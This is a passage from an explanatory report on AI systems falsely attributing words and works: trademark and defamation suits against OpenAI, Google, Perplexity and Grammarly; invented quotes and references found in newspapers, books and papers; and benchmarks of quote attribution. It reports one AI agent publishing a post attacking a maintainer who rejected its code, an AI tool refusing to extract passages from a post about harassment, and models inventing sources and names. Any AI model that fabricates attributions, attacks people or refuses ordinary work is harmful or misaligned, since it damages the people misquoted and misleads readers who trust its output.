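Eight other newspapers, led by the *New York Daily News*, sued the same companies in April 2024. They alleged that ChatGPT had credited *The Denver Post* with research suggesting that smoking can cure asthma. This suits a dilution claim well because the invented research could damage the newspaper's name even if no reader was confused about who made the chatbot.

Dilution law protects only trademarks that the general public across the United States recognises, a standard that is hard for a regional newspaper to meet. But in April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) held that the newspapers had plausibly alleged that the trademarks at issue were famous. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported that Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the dilution claims in the *Daily News* case.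 He ruled similarly that December in a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis. According to Barry Sookman's blog post *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, that ruling allows a dilution claim when an AI system puts a famous trademark on output that contains none of the owner's content.

OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations all asked for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes a trial as possible. The main arguments concern copyright. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. The chat logs could also show how often ordinary users receive invented articles, which would be far better evidence than examples lawyers selected.

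Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the publisher of the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024 for copyright infringement, false designation of origin and trademark dilution. Their complaint describes an answer that reproduced two paragraphs of a *Post* story about a dispute between an American congressman and a European commissioner, then added five paragraphs on free speech and online regulation that the *Post* had never published.

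Perplexity has accused the publishers of manipulating its chatbot to manufacture evidence of copying, as Shopifreaks' *Perplexity accuses Dow Jones of manipulating AI results in lawsuit* (2026) reported. In suits by *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, it blamed infringing answers on users' queries and on "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar objection to the Tow Center's test, but the EBU's journalists also found false attributions when they asked ordinary questions about the news.

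No court has decided whether Perplexity's invented text breaks trademark law. The August 2025 ruling in Dow Jones's lawsuit established only that the New York court could hear the case (Loeb & Loeb, *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc*, 2025). In April 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and a judge ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user logs (Moreno, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*, 2026).

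Reference publishers have since made the same argument. Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity over hallucinations presented as authoritative citations, and then sued OpenAI. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* notes that their complaint against OpenAI also covers text shown beside their names with undisclosed omissions. That would extend the claim from invented text to real entries with parts missing.

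### Accusations with a source attached

Defamation plaintiffs have a harder task because they must prove fault as well as falsity. Mark Walters, an American radio host who supports gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the complaint, but after more queries it replied that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the case, and ChatGPT had attributed an invented accusation to a real court document.

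Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that the suit survived a motion to dismiss. But in May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The first was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. He had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and an earlier ChatGPT reply that it could not read the document. According to ABA Journal, OpenAI's expert testified that the output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". Riehl did not believe the accusation, disproved it within about an hour and a half, and never published it.

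The second ground was that Walters could not show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's reply that this would amount to strict liability, under which a publisher is liable for every error however careful it has been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He also could not prove *actual malice*, which public figures must show. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The third ground was that he could not recover any damages.

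The argument about fault is strong. Newspapers know they will sometimes print errors, and the law does not treat that general knowledge as negligence. A chatbot developer has even less opportunity to check a particular sentence, because nobody at the company sees it before the user does. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn also argued that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and made extensive efforts to warn users about those that remained.

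The argument about the reasonable reader is weaker for people who are not in Riehl's position. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and had experience of ChatGPT's mistakes. Most people who ask about a stranger lack these advantages. A general warning also appears beside both true and false answers, so readers cannot use it to identify an invented citation.

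### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between August and October that year, including false statements that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. He also alleges that the tools invented the sources they cited, including news reports. Google does not contend that the tools' accusations against him are true.

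Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone they misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). It also relied on its disclaimers and on the Walters ruling. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Cason had ruled in Walters after discovery, whereas Adams had no evidence of which disclaimers people had seen.

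The two cases also differ over what the company knew. Starbuck says he complained publicly about false statements in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received two written notices before any of the 22 outputs. If those notices identified the same accusations and the responsible staff ignored them, Google could no longer say it knew only that its models sometimes make mistakes. Neither side gave the court the notices, so their contents remain unknown. A plaintiff suing a company must also show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

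Other parts of Starbuck's case depend on the chatbot's statements about itself. He says it admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to disbelieve the chatbot about him but believe it about Google. Adams thought the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before discovery, because Delaware law requires only that an allegation be possible. These admissions are very weak evidence, because a model can generate a precise number of users the same way it generates a convincing page number for an article that does not exist.

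The invented sources may matter more, because Adams noted that courts have treated fabricating sources as evidence of actual malice. That inference makes sense for a human reporter, who must know that a source is invented. When a model invents one, people at the company might not know, so the inference is much weaker unless the company had already been warned.

The ruling also left open whether AI output can be defamatory at all, because Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that it could. Internet companies often defend themselves with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect content that a company's own AI generates.

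Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement did not establish whether Meta was liable, and at the time of that report no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

### Gemma and Wikipedia

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google's chief executive instead of going to court. In an October 2025 letter, she wrote that Google's Gemma model, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, had invented a story about a state trooper and supported it with links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. Blackburn said that no such accusation existed and called the answer defamation, not a "harmless hallucination".

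Google replied that Gemma was a family of models for developers, and that it had never intended consumers to use them for factual questions. It removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers by other means. A company can more reasonably expect developers than the public to know that a small model invents sources. But developers build products for the public. People can also download Gemma and run it themselves, so Google cannot withdraw every copy.

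In a newer suit, James Keene, whose undercover work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 a summary described him as serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". Keene says in his complaint that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. Google may have confused him with the prisoner he befriended for the FBI.

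Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint of 14 October alleges that false statements continued into late September, long after he had told Google about them. As in Starbuck's case, his notice to Google could matter more than the original error. Google had not yet answered the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

### Real names on generated advice

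In August 2025 the widely used writing tool Grammarly introduced Expert Review, which gave paying users AI-generated comments on their writing under the names of novelists, journalists and academics. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* lists Stephen King and Steven Pinker among them, and says that none of those named appears to have given permission.

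Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly was using her name. On 11 March 2026 she filed a proposed class action in New York against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman. She objected to the use of her name and to the quality of the advice given under it. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) quotes her saying that the edits attributed to her "were making the sentences worse, more complex".

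A right-of-publicity claim does not depend on that criticism, because the company would still be using Angwin's name to sell a product without her consent even if the advice were excellent. It also does not matter whether the model hallucinated, because the company designed the feature to put experts' names on generated text.

Superhuman defended the feature by saying that it referred to the experts because their published works were publicly available, and that the mentions were for educational purposes, according to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). The feature presented its comments as "inspired" by the experts or given from their perspective. Teachers and critics do something similar when they explain how a famous author might have revised a sentence, and a reader who understood the comments that way would not think Angwin had written them.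 This argument is stronger against a claim that readers were confused than against a claim that Superhuman used her name commercially. Superhuman withdrew the feature, and Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no ruling as of June 2026.

### Correcting the record in Europe

European plaintiffs can use defamation law too. A German court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, and Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

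The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, offers a different remedy. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, even harmless ones. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. A quote credited to the wrong speaker is arguably inaccurate data about that speaker, even if flattering. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a reporter could use it against an invented byline but a newspaper could not.

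Correcting a model is much harder than correcting a database because a model has no single entry to change. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers about the public figure but could not correct only the date. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who reported from courts for years, found that Copilot presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Nieman Lab attributes the error to the words most strongly associated with his name. Blocking his name would stop Copilot from repeating the accusations, but also from crediting him with the articles he did write.

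## 2025 and 2026: invented quotes and references enter newspapers, books and science

Most of the false attributions in these lawsuits appeared only in conversations between a chatbot and its user. In 2025 and 2026, journalists, authors and scientists unknowingly published many others in their own work.

Invented quotes usually get into print after a writer asks a chatbot to summarise a long document or pick out quotes from it. The chatbot's answer includes invented sentences in quotation marks, which the writer pastes into their notes. By the time the notes become an article, nothing distinguishes these sentences from quotes the writer copied by hand. Editors then check whether the piece is clear, fair and well written. Generated quotes rarely sound wrong, so editors will usually miss them unless somebody opens the source.

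### From summary to quotation

In April 2026 *The New York Times* published an invented quote in which Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, said that "turncoats" who had joined the governing Liberals should "resign their seats tonight" and stand in by-elections. A reporter's AI tool had summarised his views and put the summary in quotation marks, and the newspaper took more than two weeks to correct the article. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) gives both this quote and the real one that replaced it. In the real quote, which is nearly as harsh, Poilievre accused the Liberals of "dirty backroom" deals but proposed that constituents be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties.

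The technology site *Ars Technica* had made a similar mistake that February, in an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular plotting library for the Python programming language. Shambaugh had rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent, a language model set up to act online by itself. The agent's account then published a post attacking him. The article credited Shambaugh's blog with several quotes that he had never said or written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content can become "part of a persistent public record".

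Shambaugh and Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, gave different explanations for the invented quotes. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot could not open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and generated plausible quotes instead. Edwards said in a statement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, that he had first asked an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code to extract passages word for word. It refused, he believed, because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He was ill with a fever at the time and, as Slashdot quotes him, "failed to verify the quotes" in his notes against the blog.

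If Shambaugh is right, a model with no source made up the quotes, but if Edwards is right, ChatGPT was given the whole post and reworded it, as Perplexity did with Sharon Graham's remarks. Edwards's account is the better evidence because he knew what he had done and Shambaugh did not. *Ars Technica* withdrew the article the day it appeared. By the end of the month it had dismissed Edwards, as Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

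In May 2026 a journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier article. The tool's input did not include that article, but the tool produced a summary anyway. *Berlingske* deleted seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotes and suspended the journalist.

In March 2026 the journalist Menno van den Bos found quotes he could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts on Peter Vandermeersch's blog about journalism. Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and former chief executive of the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis, explained that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini and then worked from the summaries. He had noticed AI-generated quotes in two posts late in 2025 but did not correct them. Mediahuis suspended him from his fellowship at the company.

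In his apology, Vandermeersch said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. That does not fit one of the posts, about a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). The post credited eight people with quotes that appeared nowhere in the issue. One of the eight points out in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that nobody can paraphrase words that do not exist, but still spent time looking for an occasion when they might have talked about "immersive knowledge". The *Guardian* reporter had the same difficulty in 2023.

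### What editing catches

The best-known newspaper case involved both invented books and invented quotes. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed "Heat Index", a summer supplement of more than 50 pages. Only five of the 15 books it recommended exist, according to Connecticut Public's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025). The other ten were invented and credited to real authors. They included *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly Isabel Allende's first climate novel, and *The Last Algorithm*, supposedly a thriller by the science-fiction writer Andy Weir about a conscious AI. The invented books suited their supposed authors, as the invented *Guardian* articles had suited the paper's reporters.

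Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had asked ChatGPT for recommendations and had not checked them. In *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, Beres and Warzel (2025) found more false attributions in the supplement. An article on hammocks quoted Mark Ellison as an official of Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison is real and had once written about hammocks for a tourism board, but he has never worked for the park or spoken to Buscaglia. Another article quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University who does not appear to exist.

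Buscaglia sent his first draft to King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, and King apparently accepted it without substantive changes. Nobody at the owner of the *Sun-Times* reviewed the supplement either. The owner's spokesman told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that they had wrongly assumed the supplier had an editorial process. Both newspapers put their logos on the cover anyway. Readers flagged the problem on 20 May, two days after the *Sun-Times* distributed the supplement.

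Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects what people believe, went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but still contained faulty quotes when it was published in May 2026. Five days after publication, a *New York Times* reporter asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quote from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. Two days later, the newspaper reported on its front page that the book contained quotes made up by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotes in the book, including a remark that the technology journalist Kara Swisher never made.

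Rosenbaum disclosed in the acknowledgments that he had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language. He says that he and his editors found many inventions, such as dead links, false identification numbers and quotes with no source. The ones they missed read well. Editing that removes only the clumsy inventions may make a book look more reliable than it is.

He also says that AI "fixed" some quotes during editing. If so, a quote could be accurate when the author typed it and false by the time the book went to the printer. Checking quotes as they go into the manuscript would not catch that, so somebody has to compare the final text with the sources after the last use of AI.

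### Invented experts

News sites have repeatedly published made-up quotes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In June 2025 the technology site WinBuzzer published a quote attributed to EFF staff member Corynne McSherry, with a link to an article she had never written. The site's founder, who wrote the story, used the quote again in two later stories. When EFF complained, he admitted that the quotes were bogus and that he used AI tools for research and citations. He said his tools made up quotes from EFF in particular, which "usually does not happen" with other sources.

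One editor's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name suppressed the model's default refusal. Reporters quote EFF on many subjects, so a model's training data contains many quotes credited to it, but the model may not have learned any of them well.

Some sites also invent the people they quote. In the spring of 2026, News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published an article quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director. Nobody at the site replied, so EFF cannot say whether a language model or a person invented them. Inventing experts avoids putting words in real employees' mouths, but it also makes the false quotes harder to catch, because no real employee will come across their own name and object.

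### Counting invented references in science

The cases in newspapers and books, like the first chatbot cases, do not show how common the problem is, so researchers have again counted scientific references, this time in finished papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a library of peer-reviewed articles.

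They first searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up titles that the software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked up those titles on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work.

An unmatched reference is not necessarily an invented one. It may contain a typing error, or cite an obscure report that no database lists. The researchers therefore used the rate before language models became common as a baseline, and counted only the excess. If 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, for example, they would attribute the extra 0.4% to language models, without having to say which individual references were invented. The real baseline was fairly stable until late 2022. The steepest rise began in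 mid-2024, and by August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

| Collection | Main fields | Excess share of references | Excess references in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| **All** | | | **12,738** |

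The widely quoted total of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a projection, because the researchers assumed the trend up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a random tenth of recent papers.

The method can show a change after 2022, but not that language models caused it. The best evidence that they did is that papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more unmatched references. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between the two is 0.44. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the researchers counted only invented titles, and only in four collections.

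The rise was spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones full of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the authors concerned seem to have mixed a few references from a chatbot with real ones.

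Existing checks removed only a minority of the invented references. Manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had a much higher rate of them than accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through. To test peer review, the researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Reviewers mostly judge a paper's methods and argument, and have little time to look up every reference.

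Specialists in language models have also published papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. The researchers used software to compare the cited titles with databases, then checked the suspicious papers by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of each year's papers. At the last of the conferences, in late 2025, the rate was 3.7%.

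Searches for invented titles miss references that give a real title but the wrong authors. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) made a smaller count of invented references, in research on computing education, for *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a conference in February 2027. They counted a reference as invented only if they could prove that some of its details were false, and found 30 in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen were entirely made up, and the other 17 had real titles but at least some wrong authors.

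Invented references have also reached governments. South Africa withdrew its policy on AI because the citations were fake, as Techdirt reported in May 2026.

### Who gets the credit

One of those 17 references credits a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. All three are prominent in computing education, but none of them wrote the paper, and the reference leaves out the people who did.

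Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern in the arXiv papers by comparing unmatched references with real ones from the same month and field, adjusting for unmatched references that were probably ordinary errors. Names in the invented references were 22% less likely to belong to a real researcher, so models often make up the names as well as the titles. When the names did belong to real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references and had been cited 58% more often. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

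This agrees with the prediction that models most often misquote well-known people. The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors, which may matter more. If writers got those references from chatbots too, the tools are directing credit towards people who already have plenty of it, and searching for invented titles won't reveal this.

The extra citations are of little benefit to scientists. A scientist credited with an invented paper may have to explain to anyone who asks for a copy that it does not exist, and someone in Weintrop's position may never learn of the false citation.

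### When inventions enter the databases

Michael Black predicted in 2022 that scientists would repeat Galactica's invented citations in real papers. Several writers now fear a loop in which a paper cites an invented work and a database built from reference lists adds an entry for it. Another author, or a chatbot with search, then finds the entry, takes it as proof that the work exists and cites it again. Developers then train new models on papers containing the citation.

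There is good evidence for the first part of the loop. Zhao and colleagues found works they could not trace to any publication, even though Google Scholar already listed them as references in other papers. The number of such works has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

Evidence that people then copy these entries is weaker. Sakai and colleagues give one example, a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" credited to Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. It does not exist, but Google Scholar lists it and at least two papers cite it. The second person to cite it may have copied the reference from the first paper or found it on Google Scholar. But chatbots could also have given both people the same invented reference separately, just as GPT-4 repeatedly credited one invented book to the same authors.

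An unusual mistake is better evidence of copying, because two people are unlikely to make it independently. Sakai and colleagues found that databases list one real paper with the wrong identification number, and hundreds of later papers repeat that number. The error may not have come from a language model, but its repetition shows that authors copy from databases without opening the work, so an invented reference could spread the same way.

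Zhao and colleagues argue for the last part of the loop, in which models learn or retrieve the inventions, but do not measure it. Developers train models on open-access papers, but a reference that appears once or twice may have little effect on a model. Retrieval seems the more immediate risk, because a search tool needs only one copy. In one small counterexample, the CJR writer searched for their own invented quote, and Google's AI Overviews pointed to a real speech by someone else instead of repeating the quote.

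The loop would also make invented references harder to count. Zhao and colleagues accepted a work as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. They would therefore count an invented reference as real if enough papers had copied it, as would any other study that relies on the same databases to check whether references exist.

### Who should have checked

Most of the writers caught publishing invented quotes have taken the blame. Buscaglia told NPR that the mistake was "on me 100 percent", and Rosenbaum wrote that he should have found the errors himself. The *New York Times* said in its correction that the reporter should have checked what the tool produced. There is a good case for blaming the writer, who chose the tool, usually knew that such tools invent things, and put their own name on the result. Edwards, for example, covered AI for a living.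 A writer who has the source can search it for the exact words of a quote in a few seconds.

Scientific publishers are starting to enforce the same duty. The Association for Computing Machinery says it may retract papers over problems caused by AI, and arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, according to Denny and colleagues. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, because an author may have copied an invented reference from a database without using AI. They would rather give authors software that checks references before submission. Bans would also fall mainly on newcomers. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers.

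Others hold the organisations responsible. Melissa Bell, who runs the company that owns the *Sun-Times*, wrote in an apology that "AI didn't submit the stories" or print them: "People did" (quoted in Belshaw, *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*). Pixel Envy asks whether anyone at *Ars Technica* compares quotes with their sources before publication. Part of the reason nobody does is that publishers pay too little to cover checking. Buscaglia, who freelanced at night after a day job, told Beres and Warzel that he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words.

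Rosenbaum accepts part of the blame but also accuses the AI companies. He asks whether hallucinations are part of a business model in which charming answers matter more than true ones. His evidence is poor. He asked ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and published the reply, which is no more a company statement than the chatbot's "admissions" in Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. The design of the tools is a better reason to blame the companies. The tools put quotation marks around paraphrases, and a writer can only check for this afterwards, whereas the company could have software compare each quote with the document before displaying it.

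That argument applies best when the tool has the document, as ChatGPT did in Edwards's account. It does not excuse a writer who publishes the result, because the writer, like the company, could have prevented the error.

The Irish journalist Fintan O'Toole went further, concluding from Vandermeersch's case that there is no effective "responsible use of AI" in this kind of journalism, CJR reports. Summaries save time because the writer does not have to read the original, but checking a summary properly means reading the original anyway, so no time is saved.

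Rules against AI have not prevented these cases. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create material, according to Bauder (2025) in *Fictional fiction*. *Ars Technica* prohibited AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled, and *Berlingske* banned AI from writing articles. Pixel Envy says a complete ban would be hard to maintain now that spelling and grammar checkers use the same technology.

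O'Toole's argument is strong for summaries but weaker for finding quotes. A reporter with a two-hour transcript can ask a chatbot for the passages about pensions, find each one in the transcript, read the text around it, and copy the quote from there. That takes far less time than reading the whole transcript, and no words generated by the chatbot reach the article. The reporter may still miss a better quote that the chatbot overlooked.

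## 2026: recalling a source and copying from one are measured apart

A chatbot has to copy accurately when a reporter asks it to find the passages about pensions in a transcript, but it has to rely on what it recalls from training when the reporter asks who said a half-remembered line and attaches no document. Its answers are fluent in both cases, and a single error rate for "quotes" or "citations" can mix the two tasks.

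In 2026 several research groups tested recall and copying separately. From memory, the best models named the right author of a quotation about a quarter of the time. With the text in view, most of the recent models copied at least 94% of their quotes word for word. The size of the gap suggests that recalling and copying are different abilities.

### Who said it

For *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AttriBench from a collection of 500,000 quotations. They kept quotations of 5 to 30 words, dropped any that the collection credited to several people, and allowed each author at most ten. To compare how models treat authors of different races and sexes, they matched the authors for fame, measured by the number of Google results for each name. The main set has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people, with equal numbers from Black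 women, Black men, white women and white men. A second set of 7,656 quotations compares four racial groups.

The researchers asked 11 models three times to name the author of each quotation. The models could not use search, and all but one had step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 was right 26.7% of the time on the main set and 22.6% on the second. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well, while at least six other models scored below 10% on both sets.

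The researchers then added five quotations with their authors to the prompt, always including the quotation they were asking about, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The models and the question were the same, so the earlier errors came from a failure to recall who said the words.

The 26.7% therefore measures unaided recall. Searching for the exact words would identify many of the authors, and reasoning before answering might reveal that an answer is a guess. The figure also depends on which authors the researchers included, because every model did better on more famous ones, and this pattern was clearest in the strongest models.

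Fame does not explain all the differences. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right about ten percentage points more often for white men than for any other group, although the groups were equally famous. For 3,188 of the quotations, Berman and colleagues also counted the search results containing both the quotation and its author's name. The counts were similar for all four groups, so the gap does not seem to be due to rarity either, which causes many errors according to the statistical theory.

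Guessing might explain the difference. White people make up 82% of the authors in the original collection, and men 64%. If quotations elsewhere are similarly skewed, a model that guesses a typical author will be right more often about white men. Analysing the names the models gave in their wrong answers would test this idea, but Berman and colleagues did not do so.

### A wrong name or no name

A model that does not know an author can guess or decline. Berman and colleagues report how often each model gave no name, so the share of wrong names follows by subtraction. They also ran a version that never mentioned the author and asked only for a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written. These are the results on the main set for GPT-5.1 and for Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot:

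| | GPT-5.1, asked for the author | GPT-5.1, asked for the context | Kimi-K2.5, asked for the author | Kimi-K2.5, asked for the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 26.7% | 13.0% | 22.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong name | 60.3% | 29.2% | 66.5% | 49.2% |
| No name | 13.0% | 57.8% | 11.0% | 34.4% |
| **Right, as a share of answers with a name** | **31%** | **31%** | **25%** | **25%** |

When asked for the author, GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name more than four times as often as it gave none. A request for the author may lead a model to guess, but GPT-5.1 also gave a wrong name in 29% of its answers to the context question, which did not ask for one.

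The bottom row shows that, for both models, the names kept in the summaries were no more accurate, as they should have been if the models had left out names because they were unsure. Leaving out names halved both the wrong and the right attributions by GPT-5.1. The summaries may have been more accurate than they look, because software picked out the names and could have counted someone a summary only mentioned, such as a political leader of the period, as the author.

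Berman and colleagues call the missing names *suppression*. The term fits best when the model can supply the name but leaves it out, and many of GPT-5.1's nameless summaries concerned authors it could not have named anyway. It named Alice Walker when asked who wrote one of her lines, but left her out when asked for the context. Across all the quotations, its correct answers fell from 26.7% with the first question to 13.0% with the second, so it lost the correct name for about 14% of them.

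Suppression is easier to isolate when the prompt contains the right author. With the name supplied, GPT-5.1 still left it out of about 4% of its summaries and DeepSeek-V3.1 out of about 17%. When the request included the words "mentioning the author if relevant", every model named the author almost every time. When models relied only on memory, they omitted the names of white men 10 percentage points less often than those of Black men or white women, and 15 points less often than those of Black women.

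### References from memory

Larger tests of memory use scholarly references, which are easier to check in bulk. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. They extracted 331,809 references and could not match 50.29% of them to any publication. The unmatched share ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, and was 50.92% for GPT-5.

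The prompt made these rates higher than they would be in conversation. It required the exact number of references and forbade explanations and apologies. A model that could recall only six suitable papers had to invent four or break the instructions. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline for comparing models, and warn against reading them as estimates of everyday use.

Xu and colleagues turned on online search and step-by-step reasoning for half the requests, using a third-party service. The average rate barely changed, from 52.65% to 54.78%, though GPT-5's rose from 42.54% to 58.97%. Looking up each reference should have improved the results a great deal, so the models may not have actually searched. Xu and colleagues say the settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

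The share of references with no match varied widely by field and date. Across all the models, it was 28.80% for language processing and 80.19% for digital libraries. It was 27.61% for references that the models dated to 2000 and 98.75% for those they dated to 2025.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* tested the effect of dates directly. The researchers wrote 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a given claim, in fields from medicine to the humanities. They asked four models without search for a paragraph with five references, then added constraints. One limited the references to a period ending in 2025, typically five years long. Another asked for a survey of several approaches with eight references. A third told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, which made little difference by itself. The 17,443 references produced these shares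 of confirmed works:

| Model | No constraint | Recent years only | Survey | All three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

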